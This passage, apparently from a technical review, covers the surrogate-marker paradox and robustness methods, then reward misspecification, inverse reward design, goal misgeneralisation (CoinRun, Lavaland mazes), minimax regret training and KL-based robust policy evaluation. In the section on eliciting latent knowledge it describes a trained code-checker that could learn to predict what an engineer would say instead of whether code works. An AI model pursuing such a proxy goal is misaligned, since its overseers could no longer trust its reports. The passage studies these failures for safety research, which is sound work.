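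| Route to the paradox | Deaths without the drug | Forecast from the proxy | Deaths with the drug | Meets Prentice's criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that bypasses the proxy | 5.4% | 3.6% | 7.6% | No |
| Confounding | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% | No |
| Association that does not hold throughout | 5.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% | Yes |

The forecasts use the relationship between heartbeat and death in untreated patients. For the last drug, the forecast comes from a straight line through the three groups, weighted by their size. The full curve would have given the correct 5.8%. The proxy meets Prentice's criterion for that drug because patients with the same number of extra beats have the same risk with or without it. A proxy can therefore meet the criterion and improve while more patients die.

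In the confounding example, the proxy fails even though the drug acts only through the heartbeat. Among patients with regular heartbeats, 5.5% die with the drug and 2% without it, because the treated group now includes the frail patients. This difference looks like a side effect. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report this objection: doctors measure the proxy after treatment, so comparing patients with equal proxy values undoes the randomisation. Such a comparison can also hide a real side effect.

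The arrhythmia drugs probably harmed patients through effects that the proxy didn't capture. A proxy can still be useful despite such harm. If every drug of a given type has the same fixed toxicity, the ones that improve the proxy most will still save the most patients. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that this fails when toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit, because a larger improvement in the proxy may then bring no gain in survival.

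Stricter conditions can rule out the paradox. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes two that VanderWeele published in 2013, which apply separately to each kind of patient. First, the expected outcome never falls when the proxy rises, or when a patient with a given proxy value receives the treatment. Second, the treatment never lowers the probability that the proxy exceeds any given level. These conditions are enough because raising the untreated patients' proxy values to match the treated group's cannot lower the average outcome, and neither can then adding the treatment's remaining effect at each proxy value. All three invented drugs violate the first condition.

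These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that violates them may still be safe. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) came closer to an exact test. If its criteria fail, the same data could have come from at least one process that involves the paradox. According to later papers, this work covers only the case where proxy and outcome each have two possible values. All such criteria concern averages, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* shows that a proxy can satisfy VanderWeele's conditions even though some individuals improve on the proxy and are harmed.

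### When a new study measures only the proxy

Researchers can check these conditions only in a study that measured the true outcome, and there they can see directly whether the treatment did harm. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, therefore call such checks arguably irrelevant. The practical problem arises when Study A measured both the proxy and the true outcome, but Study B measured only the proxy, which improved. Researchers then want to know whether the treatment could have done harm in Study B.

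Let μ₁(s) be the average outcome of treated patients with proxy value s, and μ₀(s) the same for the control group. If we knew these two curves for Study B, we could calculate the treatment's effect as

Δ = average of μ₁(S) over treated patients − average of μ₀(S) over control patients.

In one of Hsiao, Tian and Parast's simulations, the sign of the treatment effect Δ changes between studies. The average outcome at proxy value s is μ₁(s) = s + 3 with treatment and μ₀(s) = 2s − 1 without, and the two curves cross at s = 4. In Study A the average proxy is 4 with treatment and 3 without, so the average outcomes are 7 and 5 and the effect is +2. In Study B the average proxies are 5.25 and 4.75. If the curves stay the same, the average outcomes are 8.25 and 8.5, and the effect is −0.25. The treatment improves the proxy in both studies, but most of Study B's patients have proxy values above 4,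 where the average outcome at a given proxy value is lower with treatment than without.

Carrying both curves over from Study A gives the right answer in this example. The usual methods do this, as do economists who combine several early measurements into a surrogate index. But the curves may change between the studies, which is called concept shift, and nobody can check for this without outcomes from Study B.

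### Resilience measures

Hsiao, Tian and Parast's solution is to try many curves that resemble Study A's and see how often the treatment would be harmful. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Estimate the two curves from Study A, using a moving weighted average of outcomes at nearby proxy values.
2. Add a random deviation to each curve to get a possible pair of curves for Study B.
3. Apply this pair to the proxy values from Study B and calculate Δ.
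4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 500.
5. Summarise the 500 values of Δ.

The *resilience probability* is the share of the simulated effects that are below zero, so a high value is bad, despite the name. The *resilience bound* is a low percentile of the simulated effects, such as the 10th, in which case 90% of them are better than the bound. The *resilience set* contains every setting for the size and shape of the deviations that keeps the bound at or above zero.

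The deviations can come from a Gaussian process, which generates smooth random curves. The parameter σ² controls how far a curve strays, and θ controls how wide a stretch of the curve moves together. Δ then follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, so the resilience probability is Φ(−m/d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 10th-percentile bound is m − 1.28d. A larger θ tends to increase d because deviations that span more of the curve cancel less in the average.

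Hsiao, Tian and Parast applied the procedure to two HIV trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment. The proxy was the change in the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, over 24 weeks. The true outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. Study A had 830 patients with both measurements, and Study B had 352 with only the CD4 count. The table shows the results for three kinds of random deviation.

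| Kind of deviation | Resilience probability | Resilience bound (10th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.014 | 0.408 |
| Polynomial | 0.036 | 0.308 |
| Fourier series (sums of waves) | 0.144 | −0.184 |

With the Gaussian process, 7 of 500 simulated effects were harmful. With the Fourier series, 72 were harmful, and the bound fell below zero. The data were the same, so the conclusion depends on which deviations the researchers allow.

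The Fourier result may have a simpler explanation than the rapidly oscillating curves to which Hsiao, Tian and Parast attribute it. Working backwards from the normal formula gives all three versions a central forecast of about 1, so they differ mainly in their spread. The Fourier version includes a random constant that moves each group's whole curve up or down, with a variance of 0.409, compared with 0.0818 for the polynomial version's constant. Since the two groups' constants are independent, the Fourier constants alone give Δ a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.409), or about 0.90. A forecast of 1 with that spread would be negative about 13% of the time, close to the reported 14.4%, so the oscillations may have contributed little.

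The method therefore replaces the assumption that the curves stay the same with an assumption about how far they can move. A single earlier study can't show how much curves vary between studies, so researchers have to choose how much variation to allow. The resilience set makes that choice explicit. In the HIV example, it includes θ = 1 with σ² = 1.25 but not θ = 5 with σ² = 5, so a doctor who thinks the larger deviations are realistic should not rely on the CD4 count in Study B.

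### Learning the size of the deviations from several trials

Researchers can use several earlier trials to estimate how much the relationship between the proxy and the outcome varies. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on a method by Elliott and colleagues, which assumes that the treatment's effects on the proxy and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution across trials. Suppose the average effects are 1 on the proxy and 0.5 on the outcome, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. If a new trial finds a proxy effect of s, and we ignore sampling error, the effect on the outcome has a mean of 0.1 + 0.4s and a standard deviation of 0.3. Even with this high correlation, the risk that the treatment makes the outcome worse is 16% for s = 0.5, and it falls to 5% for s = 1, the average proxy effect.

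Hsiao and Parast's 2026 extension of the resilience probability does not require such a simple distribution. It uses all the earlier trials to estimate an average curve for each treatment group and how far individual trials typically deviate from it. It then simulates outcomes for the new trial and counts how often the treatment does harm. The average curve has to be flexible. In one simulation with ten earlier trials, the true risk was 0.078, and the average estimate was 0.082 with a flexible curve but 0.838 with a straight line.

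The real data came from a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs, risperidone and haloperidol. The proxy was improvement on an 18-item symptom scale, and the true outcome was improvement on a longer, 30-item scale. Hsiao and Parast treated each of 28 psychiatrists' patients as a separate trial and held out two of these trials. With risperidone, both outcomes had improved in the first held-out trial, but in the second the proxy had improved while the true outcome had worsened. The estimated risk of this paradox was 0.02 in the first trial and 0.15 in the second.

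Hsiao and Parast conclude that the method can tell such cases apart. This example can't support that conclusion, because the standard errors of these two estimates (0.345 and 0.308) were much larger than the difference between them. Some of these "trials" also had as few as six patients per drug, so the apparent paradox may have been due to chance. The simulations are better evidence, although most used data that fit the method's assumptions.

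With several trials, researchers no longer have to choose the size of the deviations, but they must assume that the new trial differs from the earlier ones only as much as those differ from one another. This assumption is reasonable for another trial of the same drug in a similar hospital, but much less so for a new type of drug.

### Robust surrogate markers

Even a perfect randomised trial can't show how each patient would have fared under both the treatment and the control, because each patient receives only one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. They rescale the proxy so that the treatment's effect on it predicts the effect on the true outcome as well as possible for individual patients.

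Let D_S be the difference the treatment makes to a patient's proxy and D_Y the difference it makes to the true outcome. With one proxy and a multiplier β, the proxy's usefulness is the amount of squared error it removes:

R = E(D_Y²) − E[(D_Y − β·D_S)²] = 2β·E(D_S·D_Y) − β²·E(D_S²).

Setting β = 0 means ignoring the proxy and gives R = 0. If R is negative, the proxy is worse than nothing.

The difficulty lies in E(D_S·D_Y). Writing 1 for treatment and 0 for control, it equals

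E(S₁Y₁) + E(S₀Y₀) − E(S₁Y₀) − E(S₀Y₁).

A trial can measure the two averages with plus signs. The two with minus signs combine a patient's proxy under one treatment with the same patient's outcome under the other, and nobody observes both. Suppose all four variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and proxy and outcome have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The measurable terms then add up to 1, but the same trial data are compatible with different values of E(D_S·D_Y). It is 1 if the unobserved correlations are both 0, and −0.4 if they are both 0.7, in which case patients whose proxy improves more tend to do worse.

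An earlier method handled this by assuming that a patient's results under treatment and control are independent. Liu and colleagues instead consider a range of possible dependence between them and choose the β with the highest worst-case R. This is a maximin choice, as in robust optimisation.

The measure can shrink to zero when the data don't settle whether E(D_S·D_Y) is positive or negative. Suppose E(D_S²) is 1 and the data allow any value of E(D_S·D_Y) between 0.2 and 0.8. For a positive β, the worst-case R is 0.4β − β², which is highest at β = 0.2, where it equals 0.04. If the data instead allow values from −0.1 to 0.8, every β other than 0 has a negative worst case, so the best choice is β = 0 and the measure is zero. A zero shows that the data can't rule out harmful misalignment, but it doesn't prove that the proxy is bad. Information about patients before treatment can narrow the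 range by accounting for part of the unobserved dependence.

Liu and colleagues warn that this protection does not by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox. Suppose the treatment raises the proxy by 3 and the outcome by 1 in half the patients, and lowers the proxy by 1 and the outcome by 3 in the other half. The average proxy rises by 1 and the average outcome falls by 1, which is the paradox. But the product of the two effects, D_S·D_Y, is 3 for every patient, so they are perfectly aligned by the method's measure. Researchers need to check the average effects separately.

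To apply the measure to a new population, Liu and colleagues allow covariate shift in patients' recorded characteristics but assume no concept shift. The original trial must also include every kind of patient found in the new population.

One test of the method used kidney disease, with the change in kidney function after 18 months as a proxy for the change after two years. The target was a 255-patient trial of a very-low-protein diet, and three other trials were the sources. Standard errors are in brackets in the table. The robust measure is R divided by an upper limit on E(D_Y²), so a proxy that explained everything would score at most 1.

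| Source trial | Treatment | Patients | Robust measure | Robust forecast of the effect | Forecast assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | Low-protein diet | 584 | 0.282 (0.182) | 2.34 (2.75) | 2.33 (9.20) |
| DAPA-CKD | Dapagliflozin | 4,041 | 0.596 (0.265) | 1.25 (0.72) | 1.46 (1.48) |
| ALTITUDE | Aliskiren | 8,150 | 0.000 (0.253) | −0.00 (2.17) | 3.88 (8.42) |

The effect measured directly in the target trial was 1.66, with a standard error of 0.72. With ALTITUDE, the largest source, the robust method gave the proxy no weight and forecast no effect, while the independence assumption gave a forecast more than twice the measured effect. With DAPA-CKD, the independence assumption came slightly closer to the measured effect than the robust method did, but its forecast was less precise. Most of the standard errors are too large to tell which method is more accurate.

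The proxy and the outcome here are the same measurement taken six months apart, so this should have been an easy case, but the assumption about what stays the same is a harder problem. The source trials tested a different diet and two drugs, and the analysis adjusted only for age, sex and two measures of kidney function at the start. Patients who match on those four characteristics need not respond to dapagliflozin as they would to a very-low-protein diet. Hsiao, Tian and Parast's measures can allow for such a change, but only if someone can say how large it might be.

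## What if deployment contains something the designers never tested?

Deployment can include kinds of cases that never occurred in development, such as patients unlike any in the original trial. The designers may never have considered what the policy should do in such cases.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that chooses flights. Its designer would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first rewards only low prices, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one in training. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid. In development, the reward she wrote had led to the same choice as the reward she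 meant, so she could not detect the difference from the program's choice.

### Why development can't settle the question

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that training in such an environment may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal outside training, provided the training method does not favor some of the policies that are optimal in training over others. This can happen because a policy that switches to the other goal only in new situations is still optimal in training.

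Correct feedback during training does not settle which policy a program learns. Suppose a program is trained to say whether code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example accurately. The program could learn to predict whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has faults the engineer would miss. The proof shows that a program of the second kind is possible, but not how likely it is, because real training methods favour some policies over others.

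Even if deployment contains no new objects, familiar actions can have new consequences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an inferred reward is safe to reuse from a different starting state, but not when actions have different consequences. Suppose an action leads to result A or result B with equal probability. Adding 10 to the reward for A and subtracting 10 from the reward for B leaves the action's average reward unchanged, so behaviour stays the same. If A becomes 90% likely in deployment, the same adjustment raises the average by 8. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that a reward can be indistinguishable from the true one in training and still take any value for actions whose consequences have changed.

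Even if everyone agrees on the goal, development data can fit two different accounts of how the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in development, where 40% of patients have good blood pressure. It is then used on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has corrected. The paper gives two causal models that fit the development data equally well, and the table shows the success rates they imply.

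| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Development, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure corrected, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure corrected, second model | 80% | 40% |

Given the data, treatment 1 could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0 for the new patients. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also show when behaviour in development rules out a choice. This is more likely if the new condition was already common in development, because fewer outcomes are then unknown.

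### Inverse Reward Design

If several rewards fit the development environment, a system could treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true reward rather than as its definition. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer tends to write a proxy reward that produces behaviour that scores well on the true reward in the environment she has in mind. A system that knows this environment can infer which true rewards would explain her choice.

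In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the true weights, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true weights are w, given what she wrote, is

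P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing her reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ) over all the proxy rewards she could have written, where φ stands for the features each would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) compares her choice with her alternatives.

Suppose a robot can reach its target in 6 steps, 3 of them on grass, or in 8 steps on dirt. Each step subtracts 1 from its score, and grass may or may not carry an extra penalty of 2 per cell. The designer chooses between a reward that leads to the grass route and one that leads to the dirt route, and she picks the second. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 98% if grass carries the penalty (the dirt route scores −8 and the grass route −12) and 12% if it doesn't (−8 and −6). If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, her choice raises the probability that grass carries the penalty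 from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 89%.

We can now add an unknown weight for lava, which is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. Neither training route crosses lava, so this weight doesn't change the numerator or Z(w), and all three values remain equally likely. Her proxy gives lava a weight of 0 only because she didn't think of it, so that 0 correctly has no effect on the probabilities.

The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Maximising the average reward would not help, because that is the same as using the average weights, and lava's average weight is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior and choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

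maximise over ξ: the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

If a 5-step route in deployment crosses one lava cell and a 9-step detour crosses none, the lava route is worth −15, −5 or +5, and the detour is worth −9. The robot takes the detour because −9 is better than the lava route's worst case, −15, even though the lava route has the better average, −5.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often a robot using their method touched lava, compared with one that took the proxy reward literally.

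In the *side-effect* version, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy reward's weight on lava had never affected behaviour in training. In the *broken-correlation* version, two sensors reported the terrain and always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the first sensor. The posterior gave similar probability to rewards relying on either sensor, so planning for the worst case favoured the real target, on which both sensors agreed. The method made the robot touch lava less often in both versions.

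The harder version removed the terrain labels. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. She fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains. Many sets of weights fit those examples about equally well but assign lava very different rewards, some of them negative. The robot planned for the worst case among these weights, so it stayed away from lava even though nobody had defined it.

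Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then wrote a reward for the labels. The classifier could label a lava cell as the target, and the cell then received the target's reward. Inverse Reward Design had less evidence that the cell was unusual, because the labels left much of it out.

Lavaland was an easy test of caution because the only unfamiliar terrain was dangerous, so a robot that avoided everything new would have done well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. In the example above, lava's possible weights were symmetrical, so the robot would have taken the detour even if the unknown cell had been worth +10. The experiment didn't measure how much reward the robot would lose by avoiding unfamiliar things that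 are good.

The plan also depends on the *reference point*, the behaviour that counts as zero reward. Suppose action A is worth 5 under one sampled reward and 2 under another, while action B is worth 1 and 3. A has the better worst case, 2 against 1. If we measure both actions relative to B, A is worth +4 or −1 and B is always worth 0, so B has the better worst case. Using the starting state as the reference point makes the robot inclined to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using the average features from training makes it default to familiar behaviour, and this worked best in preliminary tests. The researchers expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

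The candidate rewards must also include the true reward or something close to it. If the features were the red, green and blue values of a terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wanted. The method assumes that designers make independent errors, but a real designer may make the same mistake repeatedly. It also has to solve a planning problem during inference, which limited the experiments to small maps.

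Two later methods collect more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has her write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. Mindermann and colleagues ask her to choose between small sets of rewards, including some that lead to poor behaviour. In the flight example, she would choose between a reward that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. Choosing the second shows that she minds overnight flights, although neither flight is the best available. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five small random questions led to better choices in new environments than the original method did. But Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was, so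 somebody still has to think of such a feature first.

### When the reward is right but the policy learns something else

A policy can also fail in new situations even when its designers wrote the correct reward. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that people give the system is an imperfect proxy. In goal misgeneralisation, the proxy is a goal that the policy learned because it fitted the training environment.

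The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the policy still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for a policy to find coins anywhere.

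A little variety in training is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over a fairly large region. They also trained a policy to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

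Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 policies to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another, and tested each policy on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object under each policy correctly predicted, for 89.73% of held-out pairs, which object the policy would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. The policies therefore behaved fairly predictably outside training, but the disagreement over colour and shape suggests that the preferred feature depends on details of the setup.

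### Why average-case training can ignore rare cases

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask how rare situations that reveal a difference between the proxy goal and the true goal can be before training misses them. A *level* is one version of an environment, such as a maze layout. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than C below the best possible. With the proxy goal "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

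A *proxy-distinguishing shift* makes the distinguishing levels more common, from a share p in training to a larger share q in deployment. The shift is dangerous when p is near zero and q is near one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise average reward over the training levels, but training time is limited and the policy usually ends slightly below the maximum. Let ε be the largest shortfall allowed in training, and scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most p. If p is no greater than ε, training can end with this policy, which can lose more than q·C in deployment. For example, with p = 0.01, q = 0.95 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.76 in deployment.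 Like Friedl and colleagues' proof, this theorem shows that the bad policy is possible, not that training will find it.

*Minimax regret* training instead minimizes the policy's largest regret (its shortfall from the best policy) in any level. The bad policy in the example has a regret above 0.8 in some levels, however rare those levels are. An *adversary*, an algorithm that chooses levels where the current policy has high regret, would therefore keep choosing those levels until the policy improved.

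Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum loses at most ε on average in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If a policy can see which level it is in, a single policy could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in every mix of levels. Conversely, only such policies come within ε of the best for every possible mix.

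The guarantee has four conditions.

1. The adversary must be able to produce the levels that occur in deployment. These levels form the uncertainty set, so the guarantee does not cover anything outside it.
2. The reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels.
3. Training must come close to the minimax optimum, which also means finding levels of nearly maximal regret. If the adversary misses the maximum by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.
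4. The policy must observe everything relevant about the level.

Lavaland would violate the second condition. The designer's reward doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that detours around it would appear to have regret, and minimax training would teach the robot to cross the lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases.

The fourth condition matters because some regret may be unavoidable. Suppose two levels look identical, but the prize is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. No policy can get its largest regret below 0.5. Training that minimizes the largest regret can therefore stop at 0.5 and leave a regret of 0.4 on other levels, even if deployment consists entirely of levels where zero regret is possible.

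### How well minimax regret worked

The experiments used three kinds of maze, each with a mouse as the player. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested every policy on a set of mostly distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly what share average-case training needed to produce policies that generalised correctly.

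| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by average-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

The researchers compared average-case training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. PLR⊥ trains on a store of 4,096 levels, replacing low-regret levels with higher-regret ones. ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones. With cheese in the corner, both methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while average-case training needed 10%. ACCEL generalised correctly in all three mazes at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000, but only when a separate program calculated each level's best possible reward exactly.

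Such a program is rarely available outside simple mazes. The practical version estimates regret as the highest reward any attempt at the level has earned, minus the current policy's average. In the keys-and-chests maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than average-case training. The training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. A policy is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate probably missed much of the regret in the distinguishing levels.

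Both methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were very rare. PLR⊥ can replay a useful level only after the ordinary level generator has produced one. The main version of ACCEL could change walls and starting positions but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. But choosing that edit required knowing that the cheese's position might matter. Some policies that did well on average still failed at particular cheese positions.

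Longer training only partly substituted for minimax regret. In the dish maze, average-case training gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% when it ran for more than the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. However, the regret-based methods take longer per step because they need extra attempts to evaluate levels. In the two cheese mazes, a run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for average-case training.

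The dish results also depend on the researchers' choice to give the policy six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which favoured the proxy goal. With one copy of each, every method was fairly robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. The 1% threshold therefore applies to this maze with this input, and other environments could have very different thresholds.

### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

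Inverse Reward Design plans for the worst reward, while minimax training plans for the largest regret. These criteria can favour opposite policies when some levels are harder than others. Suppose there are only two levels. In the hard level the cheese is in the corner, and even the best policy averages 0.2. In the easy level the cheese is elsewhere, and the best policy earns 1.

| Policy | Hard level | Easy level | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
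|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Looks for the cheese, with occasional mistakes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The corner policy has the higher worst-case reward because the hard level alone decides the comparison, so the corner policy's failure in the easy level doesn't count. Even a perfect cheese-seeking policy, with rewards of 0.20 in the hard level and 1.00 in the easy level, would only tie with it. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable reward in each level, so the hard level no longer dominates, and the cheese-seeking policy does clearly better.

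Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same problem when they trained policies against the lowest reward. In most training mixes with cheese in the corner, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. A policy learns nothing from a maze where the cheese is walled off, and these policies failed even in ordinary levels.

Regret uses the best that any policy could do in the same level as its reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a similar reference point in Lavaland. For each sampled reward, they subtracted a smoothed version of the highest total available on the map. This did not work as well there as using the average features from training. They thought this was because the maps were similar enough that a robot could usually still find a route much like the ones it had taken in training.

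## How does worst-case evaluation bound the loss from a changed environment?

Minimax training uses the worst case to improve a policy, and evaluators can use it to judge a finished one. They decide which environments the policy might meet, work out its value in each and report the lowest. The possible environments form the *uncertainty set*, and the lowest value is the policy's *robust value*:

V_robust(π) = the minimum of E_Q[Y] over all Q in the uncertainty set.

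The robust value of a policy π is the lowest average true outcome, E_Q[Y], that it produces across a set of possible deployment distributions Q. The policy is guaranteed to do at least this well on average only if the real deployment environment is in the set. Policies can have different worst environments, so comparing their robust values may mean comparing outcomes in different environments.

### A bound from total variation

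The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If this share is at most t, and outcomes lie between 0 and M, then

value in deployment ≥ value in development − M·t.

Moving a share t from the best possible outcome to the worst lowers the average by M·t, where M is the difference between those two outcomes, and no other move of that size lowers it more.

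When the invented company's hard requests rise from 10% to 50%, t is 0.4 and M is 1. The bound for policy A is 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36. A's actual value in deployment is 0.60, because its success rate is only 0.40 lower on hard requests than on routine ones. The bound is loose because it uses nothing about the outcomes except their range.

### The KL version

Much of the research on robust policy evaluation measures change by KL divergence. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, consider policies that people learn from records in one place and then use in another, such as a recommendation system that a firm takes from the United States to Europe. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution Q whose divergence from the development distribution P is at most δ, the *radius*:

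D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)] ≤ δ.

Q/P is the density ratio, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as Q gives more weight to events that are rare under P. Both the mix of cases and the outcomes for each case may change.

Nobody could check all these distributions one by one. Blanchet and colleagues use a *dual formula*, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number α:

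V_robust(π) = the maximum over α ≥ 0 of { −α·log E_P[exp(−Y/α)] − α·δ }.

The average E_P uses the development distribution, so development data are enough to estimate it. The term exp(−Y/α) is largest for the worst outcomes, and a smaller α gives them more weight in the average. Taking −α·log of that average converts it back to the scale of the outcomes. The result is close to the ordinary average when α is large and close to the worst possible outcome when α is near zero. The last term, α·δ, lowers the bound to account for the size of the set. Every α gives a valid lower bound on the policy's value, and taking the maximum gives the highest one.

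Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure, and the radius is 0.1. The formula becomes

−α·log(0.9·exp(−1/α) + 0.1) − 0.1α.

This expression is 0.70 at α = 0.5 and 0.67 at α = 2. It peaks at 0.743 when α ≈ 0.88, so the robust success rate is about 74%. In the corresponding worst environment, the failure rate rises from 10% in development to about 26%. A KL divergence of 0.1 also limits the total-variation distance to √(0.1/2), or 0.22, but the simpler bound based on that distance guarantees a success rate of only 68%.

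When outcomes can take many values, worst-case evaluation over a KL set also favours actions with predictable results. For normally distributed outcomes, the dual formula simplifies to the mean minus √(2δ) standard deviations. With δ = 0.1, a treatment that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 has a robust value of 9.1, while one that averages 11 with a standard deviation of 5 has a robust value of 8.8.

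### Estimating the robust value from old records

Evaluators often have to judge a new policy using only the records of an old one. With *importance weighting*, they give more weight to records in which the old policy did what the new one would have done. Suppose the old policy chose a detailed reply for a random 20% of requests and a short reply for the rest, and the new policy would always choose the detailed reply. Each record of a detailed reply then gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the others get 0. In general, if the new policy would have taken the recorded action, the record's weight w is one divided by the old policy's probability of taking that action. Otherwise, w is zero.

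Blanchet and colleagues estimate the average in the dual formula as

Σ wᵢ·exp(−Yᵢ/α) / Σ wᵢ

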